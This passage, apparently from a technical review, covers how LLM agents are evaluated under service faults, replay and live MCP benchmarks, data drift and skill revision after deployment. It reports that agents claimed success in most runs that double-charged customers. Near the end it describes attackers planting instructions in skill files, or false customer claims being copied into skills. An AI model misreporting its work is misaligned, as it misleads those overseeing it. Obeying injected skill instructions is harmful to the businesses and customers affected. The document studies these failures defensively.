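A careful agent might look for the refund before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in a sandbox of six simulated services, with nine models and 25,930 runs. (In this sandbox, repeating a refund has no further effect, so the danger is charging a customer twice.) Frontier models with instructions to perform each action exactly once produced duplicates at very different rates, depending on the fault:

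| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate (%) |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5 |
| The service was still processing it | 56 |
| The network delivered it twice | 74 |

Checking the records works in the first case because the completed action is already there. In the second, the agent finds nothing and retries, and both requests then go through.

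Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take. To always finish the job despite lost requests, an agent must eventually retry. If the original request is slow and takes longer than the agent waits, the agent sees the same evidence as if the request had been lost, so it acts twice. Li proves that this problem affects every strategy based on checking alone, unless there is a known limit on the delay.

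Duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4% when every action that changes data could carry a key, with no change to the models. A shop could therefore prevent many double payments by choosing a payment service that accepts these keys. It should not rely on the agent to report double payments, because the agent said the task was complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Creating faults on purpose

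A live service may go a long time without failing, so developers can use fault injection to cause failures deliberately. This usually involves a program that delays, blocks or alters responses between the agent and its tools. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, malformed outputs and out-of-date information, and fixes the random seeds so that the faults are repeatable.

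Even occasional faults affect many tasks. If each call has an independent 10% chance of failing, a task with five calls has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of at least one failure. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that randomly rejecting 10% of tool calls noticeably lowered performance.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents with faults based on problems with real MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They had a model classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects, then injected faults in the same proportions as the reported ones. The average score of agents running on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of the tasks, so the faults mainly made their answers worse rather than causing crashes. Mazumder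 and Lia saw a similar pattern in five agents, which usually failed by confidently using a wrong tool output.

The drop from 8.08 to 3.23 doesn't predict how much agents' performance would fall in ordinary use. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent, because people are more likely to report a problem that persists than a timeout that goes away. Some tasks may have become impossible once a tool failed permanently. Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix of faults as a stress test and don't claim it matches real failure rates.

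A service can also report success but change nothing, the reverse of the lost confirmation. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected this fault and three others into τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, across 1,191 runs. In the airline tasks, an agent may tell the customer that her flight has changed when the reservation is unchanged. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and also saw evidence against it. In 17 of those runs, the evidence came before the agent first used the information, so only these can show an agent overlooking evidence it already had. In the other 27, the evidence came afterwards, which suggests that the agent should have checked earlier.

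### Recording live services

Injected faults test how an agent copes with failure, but the data in a sandbox is still invented. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, used 121 live MCP servers to build tasks from real data:

1. A model looks at the available tools and proposes a goal that a user might have.
2. An agent pursues the goal on the live servers while the system records its calls and the responses.
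3. Another model turns each successful recording into a task, with a loosely worded request and a list of effects that a solution must produce.
4. A program checks that the recording itself produces those effects. If it doesn't, the task is discarded by the program.
5. Other agents attempt the task using the recorded responses.

One task asks the agent to compare the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google. Among other things, the agent must fetch a year of share prices, using either of two tools. The scoring program checks for actions like this but doesn't compare the agent's conclusions with a reference answer, which would go out of date as prices changed. An agent could therefore fetch the right data, draw the wrong conclusion and still pass.

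Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks, 50 in each of 15 categories, and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts passed (pass^3). Scores ranged from 7% for SmolLM3-3B to 51% for Qwen3.7-Max, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average score fell from 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools to 13% on those that needed five or more. The study did not include the largest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so other agents available in 2026 might have scored higher.

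The scores also probably understate how often the agents succeeded. Human reviewers checked one model's results and agreed with 95% of the passes, but they would have passed half of the attempts the program failed (230 of 461).

### What replay gives up

Replay can cause a false fail. An agent gets the recorded response if its call is similar enough to a recorded one, and an error otherwise. Suppose the recording contains a search for a refund by order number. An agent that searches by the customer's email address would get an error, even though the real service would have found the refund.

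Kamiński and colleagues accept this limitation to give every model the same conditions. An agent can reorder its calls or add others, but it can't succeed by a route that depends on an unrecorded call. Their system also has a live mode without this restriction, but they don't use it for the ranking.

They acknowledge that an agent can fail a task because it asked a sensible clarifying question. One of the 15 categories consists of deliberately vague requests, where a real user may want the agent to ask a question. The recordings contain tool responses but no user replies.

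### How recordings go out of date

A recording also fixes the data at one moment. Kamiński and colleagues measured drift, the change over time in what a service returns or how an agent must call it, by repeating the calls from 246 recordings on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% returned exactly the recorded result. Almost all the others worked but returned something different, and 0.4% broke for an identifiable reason, such as a changed interface.

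Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those were lasting faults, the true breakage rate would be 26%.

If each call had an independent 33% chance of returning the same result, the chance that all five calls in a task did so would be:

- 0.33^5 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

It is unrealistic to assume that the results of different calls change independently, because some services change much more than others. About 90% of calls to developer tools gave identical results, compared with 19% of calls to science and health services. If a task made five calls to developer tools and those calls did vary independently, all five results would match 59% of the time. In the extreme case where a third of servers never changed and the rest always did, a five-call task on a single server would match a third of the time.

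Responses can also change in ways that don't matter, such as a new timestamp or request number. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed such details before comparing responses from 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. It found changes in 7 of 59 tools, even though the version of each server stayed the same. This rate is lower than in DynamicMCPBench, but the servers also differ, so removing these details may explain only part of the gap.

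A real change, such as a new share price, would break a test that expects last month's price, but not one that checks only whether the agent fetched the price.

### When the tools themselves change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied changes in tools as well as data. They tested 1,869 remotely hosted MCP servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They also examined the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

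Many old versions no longer run, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 write simulated updates for 123 servers. The updates changed tools, parameters or descriptions but were meant to keep the original tasks possible. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, after three updates and after five. A model judge scored how well they completed each task, from 1 to 10. These are five of the results:

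| Model | Original servers | After three updates | After five updates | Overall change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2 |

The three strongest models scored almost the same on the original servers, so a test on those servers alone would not have separated them. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less than those of the other two on the other servers.

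In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found all of them. The updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations, and missed the rest.

These declines are more likely due to the updated tools being harder to use than to agents failing to notice a change, because each agent read the current descriptions at the start of the task and had no earlier version to unlearn. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions caused the largest declines, while removing tools or parameters made little difference. An agent with a skill written for the old version would also have outdated instructions, which somebody would need to repair.

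As a check, Liu, Hu and colleagues tested three models on real earlier versions of some servers. The models scored 4% to 12% lower on these than on the current versions. This confirms that the version of a server matters, but not that updates make tasks harder.

### Scoring agents on live services

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) lets agents call live services during the scored run, so the agents encounter real rate limits and temporary errors. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 MCP servers with 220 tools, including web search, maps and financial data. For each task, experts listed the facts a correct answer should contain. A model judge gives full, partial or no credit for each fact, and the agent passes the task if its average credit is at least 75%. Pass rates for 20 models ranged from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Muse Spark.

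The judge scores only the final answer, so an agent can reach it by any route. But an agent that sent the same message twice along the way would also pass. If the data behind one of the listed facts changes, an agent that reports the new data correctly may fail. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that drift in the live services affects their results.

They also used an automated system to diagnose about 6,900 failures. Poor recovery from an error was the main cause of only about 10%, fewer than stopping too early (19%), misunderstanding the task (15%) or combining results wrongly (12%). An ordinary live run may therefore contain too few faults to show how well an agent handles them. Injecting faults provides plenty, but doesn't show how often faults occur in ordinary use.

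A benchmark can use live data without letting agents take live actions. Only 12% of the tasks in DynamicMCPBench's full collection change anything, and those run in sandboxes. This is sensible, but it means that the benchmark's real data comes mostly from services that agents only read. The shop could test a real payment by refunding a dollar to its own card, but it has no safe way to test a mistaken email on a real customer.

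### Servers chosen at random

Benchmark developers need services that work, so they leave out those that don't. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official MCP registry and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 48.8% worked, while 37.5% failed to start properly and 13.3% needed credentials. In a hand-picked set of 24 servers, 66.7% worked, but that set is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

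Of the 2,766 tools on the working servers, 58.8% had no safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set. Safety annotations are optional labels that show, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Without them, an agent has to work out from the tool's description whether an action is safe to try.

Afsar also compared these tools' descriptions with those in two benchmarks. Excluding exact copies, 16.7% of the tools in BFCL v4 closely resembled another tool in the same set, compared with 2.8% of the real tools and 0.3% of those in UltraTool. Because one benchmark was more repetitive than the real tools and the other less, the comparison doesn't support a general claim that benchmark tools are unrealistic.

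The random sample gives every server equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. A shop would choose a payment service that works, so the failure rate across the registry is a poor guide to the problems its agent will face. The rate is more relevant to an agent that searches the registry for its own tools.

### The case for frozen services

Kamiński and colleagues defend replay by arguing that a live score depends on the day of the run. In the earlier notation S(g, e, u, w), the state of the world w can change during a live test while the developer is trying to compare executors. If agent P runs on Monday and agent Q on Thursday, when the payment service is slow, Q may score lower for reasons unrelated to its ability. These changes can also bias scores more in some subjects than in others, because some kinds of service change much faster.

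This argument is strong for a leaderboard that compares models released months apart, but weaker for a shop choosing between two agents today. The shop can alternate between the agents during the same hours and repeat the test on other days. The service will still vary, but those changes are unlikely to help one agent consistently.

The argument also doesn't justify leaving out faults. Li attaches each fault to a particular action, such as the first charge to a customer, so every agent that reaches that action faces the same fault, whatever route it took. A sandbox can therefore include the timed-out refund and still test every agent under the same conditions. It can't include failures nobody has thought of, so the shop would still need some live runs to discover them.

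## Revising skills after deployment

When the shop cut its refund period to 14 days, its refund skill became outdated. A perfect test score from last month doesn't show this, because the skill was correct then. Somebody has to notice the outdated rule, correct it and check that the correction hasn't broken anything else.

A skill can be written or changed at three stages. First, a generator writes it from source material, which is the stage SkillGenBench tests. Before release, a developer can run the skill on practice tasks and rewrite it until a verifier passes the results. After release, the developer can change it in response to what happens with real customers. Strictly speaking, "skill revision" means only changes after release, although several papers also use the term for rewriting before release.

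Revising a skill after deployment is harder than rewriting it before release. During practice, the task stays the same between attempts and a hidden test contains the right answer. No such test exists for a customer who asks for an exception. The shop learns of some mistakes through complaints and never learns of others, and the payment service may change again before the developer has fixed the last problem. A bad edit to a released skill can also affect every customer until somebody notices, while a failed draft in practice wastes only computing time.

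### The revision cycle

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper finds that the agent refunded a kettle 20 days after delivery, although the new limit was already in force. A careful shop would go through these steps:

1. Notice the failure. The bookkeeper reports the refund and saves the conversation.
2. Find the cause. The developer reads the trajectory and sees that the agent followed the policy file, which lists 30 days.
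3. Propose an edit. The developer changes 30 to 14 and searches the rest of the skill for other mentions of the old limit.
4. Test new and old cases. With the edited skill, the agent must refuse the 20-day claim and still handle the exchanges and damaged goods that it handled before.
5. Release the new version, at first to a small share of customers.
6. Roll back if needed. If mistakes increase, the shop restores the version it saved.

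The second step matters because rewriting the skill won't help if the agent ignored a correct instruction or the payment service was down. In *SKILLSVOTE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model splits each trajectory into subtasks and attributes each outcome to the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the signal that reported the result. The system changes a skill only when a subtask succeeded and the agent discovered something reusable. This keeps accidental failures out of the skill, but it also means the bookkeeper's report wouldn't lead to a change until an agent handled a similar claim correctly.

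*SkillForge* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a customer-support system built at Alibaba Cloud that uses failed replies to revise its skills. One model checks each failed reply for problems with knowledge, tool use, clarification and style. The system then groups the problems across a batch, so that each edit addresses a recurring problem, and a second model traces each group to a section of the skill.

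SkillForge's editor makes the smallest change that will fix the problem and never deletes content that works. This approach is better suited to adding missing instructions than to replacing outdated ones. If the editor added the 14-day limit and left the 30-day limit in place, the agent would read two contradictory rules. Before the editor can delete the old limit, somebody has to establish that it no longer works.

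For the fourth step, *SkillGen* offers a useful way of counting. It runs the same cases with and without a skill and counts the repairs (failures that became successes) and the regressions (successes that became failures):

- net effect = (repairs − regressions) ÷ number of cases

A developer can compare two versions of a skill by running both on the same saved cases. If an edit fixes 12 of 100 cases and breaks 9, the success rate rises by 3 percentage points, but the developer should still read the 9 that broke. Some of those failures may be caused by outdated tests. For example, if the refund window was shortened this month to less than 20 days, a correctly updated skill will fail a test that still expects a refund on day 20.

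A gradual release limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. Suppose the shop handles 200 requests a day, a bad edit makes the agent mishandle 5% of them, and the shop takes three days to notice. The agent would mishandle 30 requests if the edit applied to all of them and 3 if it applied to a tenth, though the shop might take longer to notice so few failures. Rolling back the edit prevents further mistakes but doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

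### Rewriting a skill until it passes

*SkillRevise* tests skill revision before release. It takes a skill that a model wrote in one go and runs an agent with it on a task. A model then uses the trajectory and the verifier's feedback to record what failed, whether the skill was responsible and which checks already pass, so that the next edit doesn't break them. If the skill was not at fault, the system leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it edits the skill using a short list of general repair principles and runs the agent again. After at most three rounds, it keeps the version with the best result.

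On 86 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 31 without a skill, 35 with the first draft of one and 53 after editing. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 16, 17 and 44 under the same conditions. The method helped much less on 70 hard software tasks, where the first draft reduced the number Opus solved from 32 to 23 and editing brought it back up to 31.

Diagnosing what went wrong mattered more than the style of editing. GPT-5.5's total fell from 53 to 28 without the diagnosis and to 42 without the record of passing checks. It was 52 when the model could rewrite the skill freely but kept the rest of the process. After three rounds of free rewriting with only the verifier's feedback, the total was 33, slightly below the first draft's score.

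These scores come from the same tasks whose verdicts guided the editing. Editing also stops as soon as a version passes, so 53 is roughly the number of tasks that at least one of up to four versions passed once. A shop can't get the same benefit from live requests, because no verifier checks them and a customer won't repeat the conversation until the agent gets it right.

A model could write the missing tests. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a model that writes the skill with another that writes checks for it. The checking model receives the task, its input files and the agent's output, but not the skill or the benchmark's hidden tests. The writing model edits the skill until the output passes every check. The system then runs the hidden tests, which return only a pass or a fail. After a fail, the checking model writes stricter checks and the writing model edits the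 skill again. The system can run the hidden tests up to five times per task.

On 85 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% with the resulting skills, 53.5% with human-curated skills and 30.6% with none. When the writing model had only the hidden verdicts and no checks, the pass rate was 41.1%. An agent that simply read the background documents scored 42.4%, so a bare pass or fail gave the writer little to work with. (Both of these comparisons rest on single runs.)

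The model-written checks could not replace the hidden tests, though. In one task, the agent had to find a planet's orbital period from the changing brightness of its star. Its answer passed all 15 checks but failed one of the four hidden tests, because the checks allowed a 1% error and the hidden test required five decimal places. In a later round, the checking model rejected a more accurate answer than its own, 3.24156 days, because its cruder method gave 3.24158.

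Zhang, Fan and colleagues stopped revising the skills before deployment. They also left out a task that needs live Gmail and Google Calendar accounts because they could not reproduce it reliably. Their results therefore don't cover the kind of service most likely to make a skill outdated.

### Learning without a supplied verifier

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, June 2026) also removed the hidden verdicts. Its system starts with only a task and the task's environment. It searches public documentation, code and papers for knowledge to put in the skill and for facts to test the skill against, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset or the documented format of a function's output. A separate model turns those facts into tests. The system then edits the skill for up to three rounds, and searches again if a failure seems to come from missing knowledge rather than a bug.

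With these skills, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.6% on SkillsBench and GPT-5.2 scored 42.1%, compared with 25.5% and 25.0% without skills and 44.5% and 44.8% with human-written skills. The best competing automatic method was about 9 points behind in each case. On two other benchmarks, one for social reasoning and one for simulated science experiments, the lead was only 0.9 to 2.2 points.

This is good evidence that an agent can improve a skill without seeing the answers. The self-written tests covered 88.9% of what the hidden tests were meant to check. But two tests can check the same property to different standards. For example, both sets of tests checked the orbital period, and only one required five decimals.

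An agent also can't learn private rules from public sources. The shop's agent could find in Stripe's documentation how to repeat a payment request safely, but the shop's decision to shorten its refund period may appear only in an internal memo. Yan and colleagues' system freezes each skill before the final evaluation, and nothing in the experiment changes after that, although they present their work as a step towards agents that adapt after deployment.

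### Benchmarks that freeze the skill

A skill that passes the task it came from may still fail on similar ones. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, test this with 20 tasks, each in several versions with different data, for a total of 100. A model writes a skill from one version, and the same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then uses it on all of them. Zhong and colleagues evaluate three levels:

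- The skill itself: whether it covers the key steps, is clear enough to follow and is safe.
- The trajectory: whether the agent opened the skill and took the expected steps.
- The outcome: whether a program passed the result, and how many tokens the agent used.

The levels help to locate a fault, which for skills that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one pass was missing content. These skills scored 51.5 out of 100 for being clear and complete enough to execute, close to the 53.0 for human-written skills. But they covered only 41% of the key points, compared with 93% for human-written skills, and the agent solved 30.3% of the tasks with them, compared with 74.5%.

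Four ways of producing skills, each tried with six models, had average outcome scores of 27% to 31%, compared with 10.2% without a skill. In one method, a model attempted the task with its own skill, reviewed the trajectory and edited the skill. In another, it could also question a teacher that had access to the human-written skill. Zhong and colleagues extended both methods to four rounds. When the model relied only on its own review, its results improved once and then fell sharply, but they improved steadily when it had the teacher's advice.

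They conclude that improvement needs outside feedback. This is plausible, but the longer experiment used one model and one category with three tasks. In the main experiment, the teacher's method averaged 27.5% across all the models, while self-review averaged 31.1%. The teacher had also seen a working skill, which a shop facing a new problem wouldn't have.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether lessons from early tasks help with harder ones. Its 180 tasks form 30 families of six. The agent first attempts three learning tasks from each family. After an attempt, another model may write or edit a skill using a summary of the trajectory and the verifier's feedback. The skills then stay fixed for three deployment tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut and one requires several skills together. The agent also repeats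 the learning tasks with the final skills.

Lei and colleagues tested ten models. When a model wrote a skill after the first task and edited it after later failures, success on the repeated learning tasks averaged 44.1%, compared with 40.1% for agents without skills. On the deployment tasks, average success fell from 34.7% to 32.1%, with eight of the ten models doing worse and one doing better. Each model faced only 90 deployment tasks, so a drop of two or three points for any one model could be due to chance, but the agreement across models makes a general benefit unlikely.

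Agents did better with summaries of their earlier attempts, averaging 37.6% on the deployment tasks, than with skills distilled from those attempts. Distilling seems to lose details that matter later. Editing more often gave mixed results. When the editing model revised skills after every attempt instead of only after failures, GPT-5.2-Codex rose from 34.4% to 38.9% on the deployment tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 53.3% to 41.1% on the repeated learning tasks. Longer skills weren't reliably better either. When every edit had to add or update a script, reference or template, Gemini 3 Flash scored 27.8% on the deployment tasks, compared with 35.6% without skills.

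Skills can't change during SkillEvolBench's deployment tasks. The benchmark measures how well lessons carry over to new work, but a company using an agent would also want to know whether the agent can recover when those lessons don't transfer.

### Revising as new cases arrive

SkillsVote, the system that assigns a cause to each outcome, can change its skills between benchmark tasks. Liu, Yang and colleagues ran it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, starting with no skills. GPT-5.2 improved from 51.1% to 53.7%, GPT-5.4 mini from 51.7% to 52.8%, and GPT-5.5 from 79.8% to 80.7%. A simpler method that turned finished trajectories into skills without assigning causes did equally well with GPT-5.2, but it lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 4.1 points and GPT-5.5's by 1.0 point.

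GPT-5.2's average gain was small, but its score rose by 8 points on tasks of medium difficulty and fell by almost 7 on the hard ones. Frozen skills that the system had built beforehand from a different set of terminal tasks helped more, raising GPT-5.2's overall score to 58.9%. An agent learning as it goes has little experience to draw on for its early tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

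SkillForge comes closest to studying skill revision in deployment. Alibaba Cloud's agent drafts replies to customers, and human support engineers decide whether to send them. Liu, Luo and colleagues took 1,883 real tickets from five areas of the company's support work and split each area's tickets by date into four equal batches. The system revised its skills after each of the first three batches, and the last batch was the test. A language model judged whether the agent's replies were consistent with those that human experts had sent. In a sample, its verdicts matched the consensus of two experts more than 90% of the time.

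For expert-written skills, successive revisions raised the share of fully consistent replies by 4.1, 5.6 and 1.4 points, or 11 points in all. The revised skills also beat the company's existing system of decision trees and hand-tuned prompts by 13.8 points. Errors in tool use, tone and clarification kept falling, but knowledge errors stopped falling after the first revision. Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to staff who had given contradictory answers to similar tickets, and partly to experience that the experts never wrote down.

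All of these figures come from replaying old tickets, which can't show how a customer would have reacted to a different reply. In production, drafts that the engineers reject are meant to feed the same process, but Liu, Luo and colleagues report no results from that. SkillForge is evidence that revising skills using dated, real cases can help with later ones, but it doesn't show how often a revised skill harmed a customer or how often staff had to roll one back.

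### Gains and losses across versions

A single success rate can't show whether a revision fixed new problems at the expense of old ones. A score table can. Let R[i,j] be the success rate of skill version i on tasks from period j. Suppose the payment company changes how its refund service works, and the shop revises version 0 of its skill to make version 1:

| | Tasks from before the change (period 0) | Tasks from after the change (period 1) |
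|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | R[0,0] = 70% | R[0,1] = 40% |
| Version 1 | R[1,0] = 55% | R[1,1] = 65% |

The table gives three differences:

- damage from the change = R[0,0] − R[0,1] = 30 points
- gain from the revision on new tasks = R[1,1] − R[0,1] = 25 points
- loss from the revision on old tasks = R[0,0] − R[1,0] = 15 points

A shop that tracks only its current success rate sees it go from 70% to 40% to 65%. Without the 55% figure, it may conclude that the revision has solved most of the problem.

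The importance of the 55% depends on how many requests still resemble the old tasks, for example because some orders remain on the old payment system. If their share is q, version 0 succeeds on 40 + 30q percent of all requests and version 1 on 65 − 10q percent, so the revision improves overall success if q is below 0.625. When half the requests are of the old kind, version 0 succeeds on 55% and version 1 on 60%. Keeping both versions and always choosing the better one for each request would raise this to 67.5%.

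The loss doesn't matter if the old conditions never return. But the old tasks may include exchanges and address changes that don't involve the payment service, and a loss on those tasks is a fault in the revision.

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, reviewed 124 papers up to May 2026 and found that benchmarks often report final performance without showing how a collection of skills changed along the way. The same is true of the work described above. None of it measured revision in live use, and none of it filled in a whole score table:

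| | When the skill can change | What the main results compare |
|---|---|---|
| SkillRevise | Before release | Several versions on the same tasks |
| CoEvoSkills | Before release | The final version with no skill and with human-curated skills |
| OpenSkill | Before release | The final version with no skill and with other methods |
| SkillLearnBench | Before the final test | One version on several variants of a task |
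| SkillEvolBench | During the learning tasks only | The final version on learning tasks and on deployment tasks |
| SkillsVote | Between benchmark tasks | Each task with the skills available at that moment |
| SkillForge | Between batches of past tickets | Successive versions on the last batch |

SkillForge's results fill one column of the score table. They show that later versions did better on the newest tickets, but not whether those versions got worse on the oldest ones. SkillsVote's stream of tasks gives something like the diagonal (R[0,0], R[1,1] and so on), where a change in score may come from the skills or from the tasks.

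### Feedback that misleads

In deployment, the shop has to fill in such a table from the evidence it has, and customers are an unreliable source. A customer who gets a refund on day 20 is satisfied even though the agent broke the rule, while a customer who is correctly refused one may complain.

These errors don't cancel out. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in a month, overpaying 80 customers and underpaying 20. Most of the 20 complain and almost none of the 80 do. A model that revises the skill from complaints gets about 20 cases, all of which suggest that the agent should pay more. Each revision could increase the shop's losses even as customers become happier.

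Staff who know the rules give better feedback, and SkillForge relies on them. But their approval is useful only if they check the agent's work. If engineers start sending the agent's drafts with little checking, their replies will match the drafts, and measured consistency will rise without the answers getting better.

Some customers may also mislead the agent on purpose. Li's survey cites evidence that attackers can hide instructions in skill files, which agents tend to trust. Automatic revision could let an outsider add instructions to these files. If a customer falsely claims that the manager has approved refunds up to 90 days, and a model copies this into the skill as a newly discovered rule, the agent will apply it to every later customer.

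SkillsVote records whether the evidence for each outcome came from the environment or a person's review, or whether there was no clear signal. The shop could use the same distinction to decide what a change requires. A complaint might be enough to reword an email, while a change to the refund limit should require the written policy and the owner's approval.

### Testing revision as a separate component

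A benchmark developer could object that revising skills is a different ability from writing them and should have its own test. If SkillGenBench let a second model edit each skill, a high score might reflect either the writer's ability or the editor's, and the feedback would add more variation. The developer could instead give every editor the same starting skill, failures and executor, just as SkillGenBench gives every generator the same executor.

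Controlled tests are the right way to compare editors. SkillRevise removed one part at a time and found that the diagnosis was the most valuable. Controlled tests also keep the cause of a poor result clear, which experiments with live customers rarely do.

But separate scores may not predict how the parts work together. In SkillForge, skills written with knowledge of the company's past tickets initially scored 4.3 points higher than generic ones on fully consistent replies. After three revisions, the lead shrank to about 2 points. When partly consistent replies also counted, the lead grew from 3.6 points to almost 7. On both measures, a test of the first versions would have been a poor estimate of the difference after revision.

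The first skill also determines what evidence the editor gets. If the shop's original skill makes the agent refuse every late claim, the shop will have no record of exceptions that turned out well, so no editor can learn from the shop's cases when to allow one. Testing every editor on the same file of failures removes this effect. The shop can then see which editor uses that evidence best, but to learn how its agent will perform after a year of policy changes, it would have to test the writer, the editor and the feedback together.

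## Evaluation designs that would measure what is missing

The shop would learn more by starting with the fixed test, changing one condition at a time, and then combining the changes most likely to affect one another. If it released everything at once and counted failed refunds, it would learn how often refunds go wrong but not what to repair.

### One change at a time

*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) tests a fault-detection agent in three phases. The first phase varies parts of the harness, the second gives the agent inconsistent information, and the third replaces the model. Every combination of configuration and prompt runs ten times, because an agent may act differently each time.

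The shop could use the same method to compare two refund skills. Skill B tells the agent to attach an idempotency key to each refund, so that repeating a request can't pay the customer twice. Skill A leaves this out. The shop writes 100 tasks and runs each one five times with skill A, with skill B and with no skill. The agent can always look up the current policy in the company handbook. The requests stay the same throughout, although a new policy changes which of them deserve a refund. These success rates are invented:

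| Condition | What changes | No skill (%) | Skill A (%) | Skill B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| New executor | Another model and harness attempts the tasks | 55 | 78 | 72 |
| Simulated customer | The customer gives the same facts, but only when asked | 38 | 68 | 68 |
| Faulty service | Some payments go through but time out | 35 | 62 | 78 |
| New policy, old skill | The limit falls from 30 days to 14 | 50 | 48 | 48 |
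| New policy, revised skill | An editor may also change the skill | – | 74 | 70 |

In the notation S(g, e, u, w), the second row changes e, the third changes u and the next two change w.

The agent loses 18 points with skill A and 2 with skill B when the service is faulty. The faults and the executor were the same for both skills, so the 16-point difference comes from the skills. The agent with no skill loses 15 points, which suggests that this executor handles timeouts badly unless it is given instructions.

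Scores drop by 12 points with the simulated customer in all three columns, so neither skill changes this loss. The executor may be poor at asking questions, or the simulated customer may be unrealistic. Only a test with people can distinguish between these explanations.

Switching the executor lowers skill B's score by 8 points and skill A's by 2. Skill B may depend more on the original executor, but with 100 tasks a difference of this size could be due to chance.

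Time needs two rows because the policy change and the skill revision are separate events. The new policy lowers scores by 32 points with either skill but doesn't affect the agent with no skill, which reads the handbook. The outdated skills therefore cause the drop. Revising them recovers 26 points for skill A and 22 for skill B.

### Changes that matter only in combination

Some failures occur only when a service fault and a user message coincide. For example, a payment times out, the customer writes "has it gone through yet?", and the agent pays again in case the first attempt failed. An evaluation would need both a simulated customer and a faulty service to reveal this failure.

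With skill A, the simulated customer costs 12 points and the faulty service costs 18. If the losses simply added up, the agent would score 50% with both. Suppose it scores 35%. The interaction is the part that the separate losses don't explain:

- interaction = both changes − customer only − faults only + baseline = 35 − 68 − 62 + 80 = −15 points

Interactions between factors can have larger effects than the factors have separately. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed models, harnesses and benchmarks in 60,112 observations of whether an agent behaved safely. The interaction between harness and benchmark explained 3.2 times as much variation as the harness alone. The average effect of a harness was therefore a poor guide to its effect on any particular benchmark. *MedicalHarness* ran five models in five harnesses, with 8,025 attempts in total, and the harness and its interaction with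 the model explained about a quarter of the variation in scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends that developers test a grid of models and harnesses and report how often two models swap places in the ranking when the harness changes.

Testing every combination of two executors, two kinds of customer, two services and three stages of the policy change would take 32,000 attempts, compared with 8,500 for the six conditions in the table. The shop could instead test only the pairs of factors it has reason to think interact. For example, combining the simulated customer with the faulty service would take another 1,500 attempts.

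More tasks can't replace a missing condition. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out how well a benchmark ranks models when each is tested on n tasks in m harnesses:

- reliability = V ÷ (V + T/n + H/m + R/(n × m))

V is the variance in the models' lasting ability. T and H measure how much a model's relative standing depends on the task and on the harness, and R covers everything else. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflected only lasting differences. With unlimited tasks, T/n and R/(n × m) fall to zero, but H/m remains. If V and H are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with two harnesses or 0.8 with four.

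Hardy and colleagues applied this analysis to 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks. Rankings of complete agents, with each model tied to its harness, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Reliabilities for rankings of the underlying models were between 0.15 and 0.84, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised them by at most about 0.10. The same reasoning should apply to skills, so a benchmark of skills meant for many agents needs more executors as well as more tasks.

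### Five outcomes instead of one score

The success rates above cover only the final state of the shop's records. The shop should record five outcomes for each skill:

- **Final state:** whether the database holds the right refund and no unwanted change.
- **Forbidden effects:** whether the agent did something it must never do, such as paying twice or writing to the wrong customer.
- **User judgement:** whether the customer thinks the agent dealt with the request.
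- **User effort:** how many messages, answers and corrections the customer had to supply.
- **Consistency:** how often every attempt at a task succeeds (pass^k).

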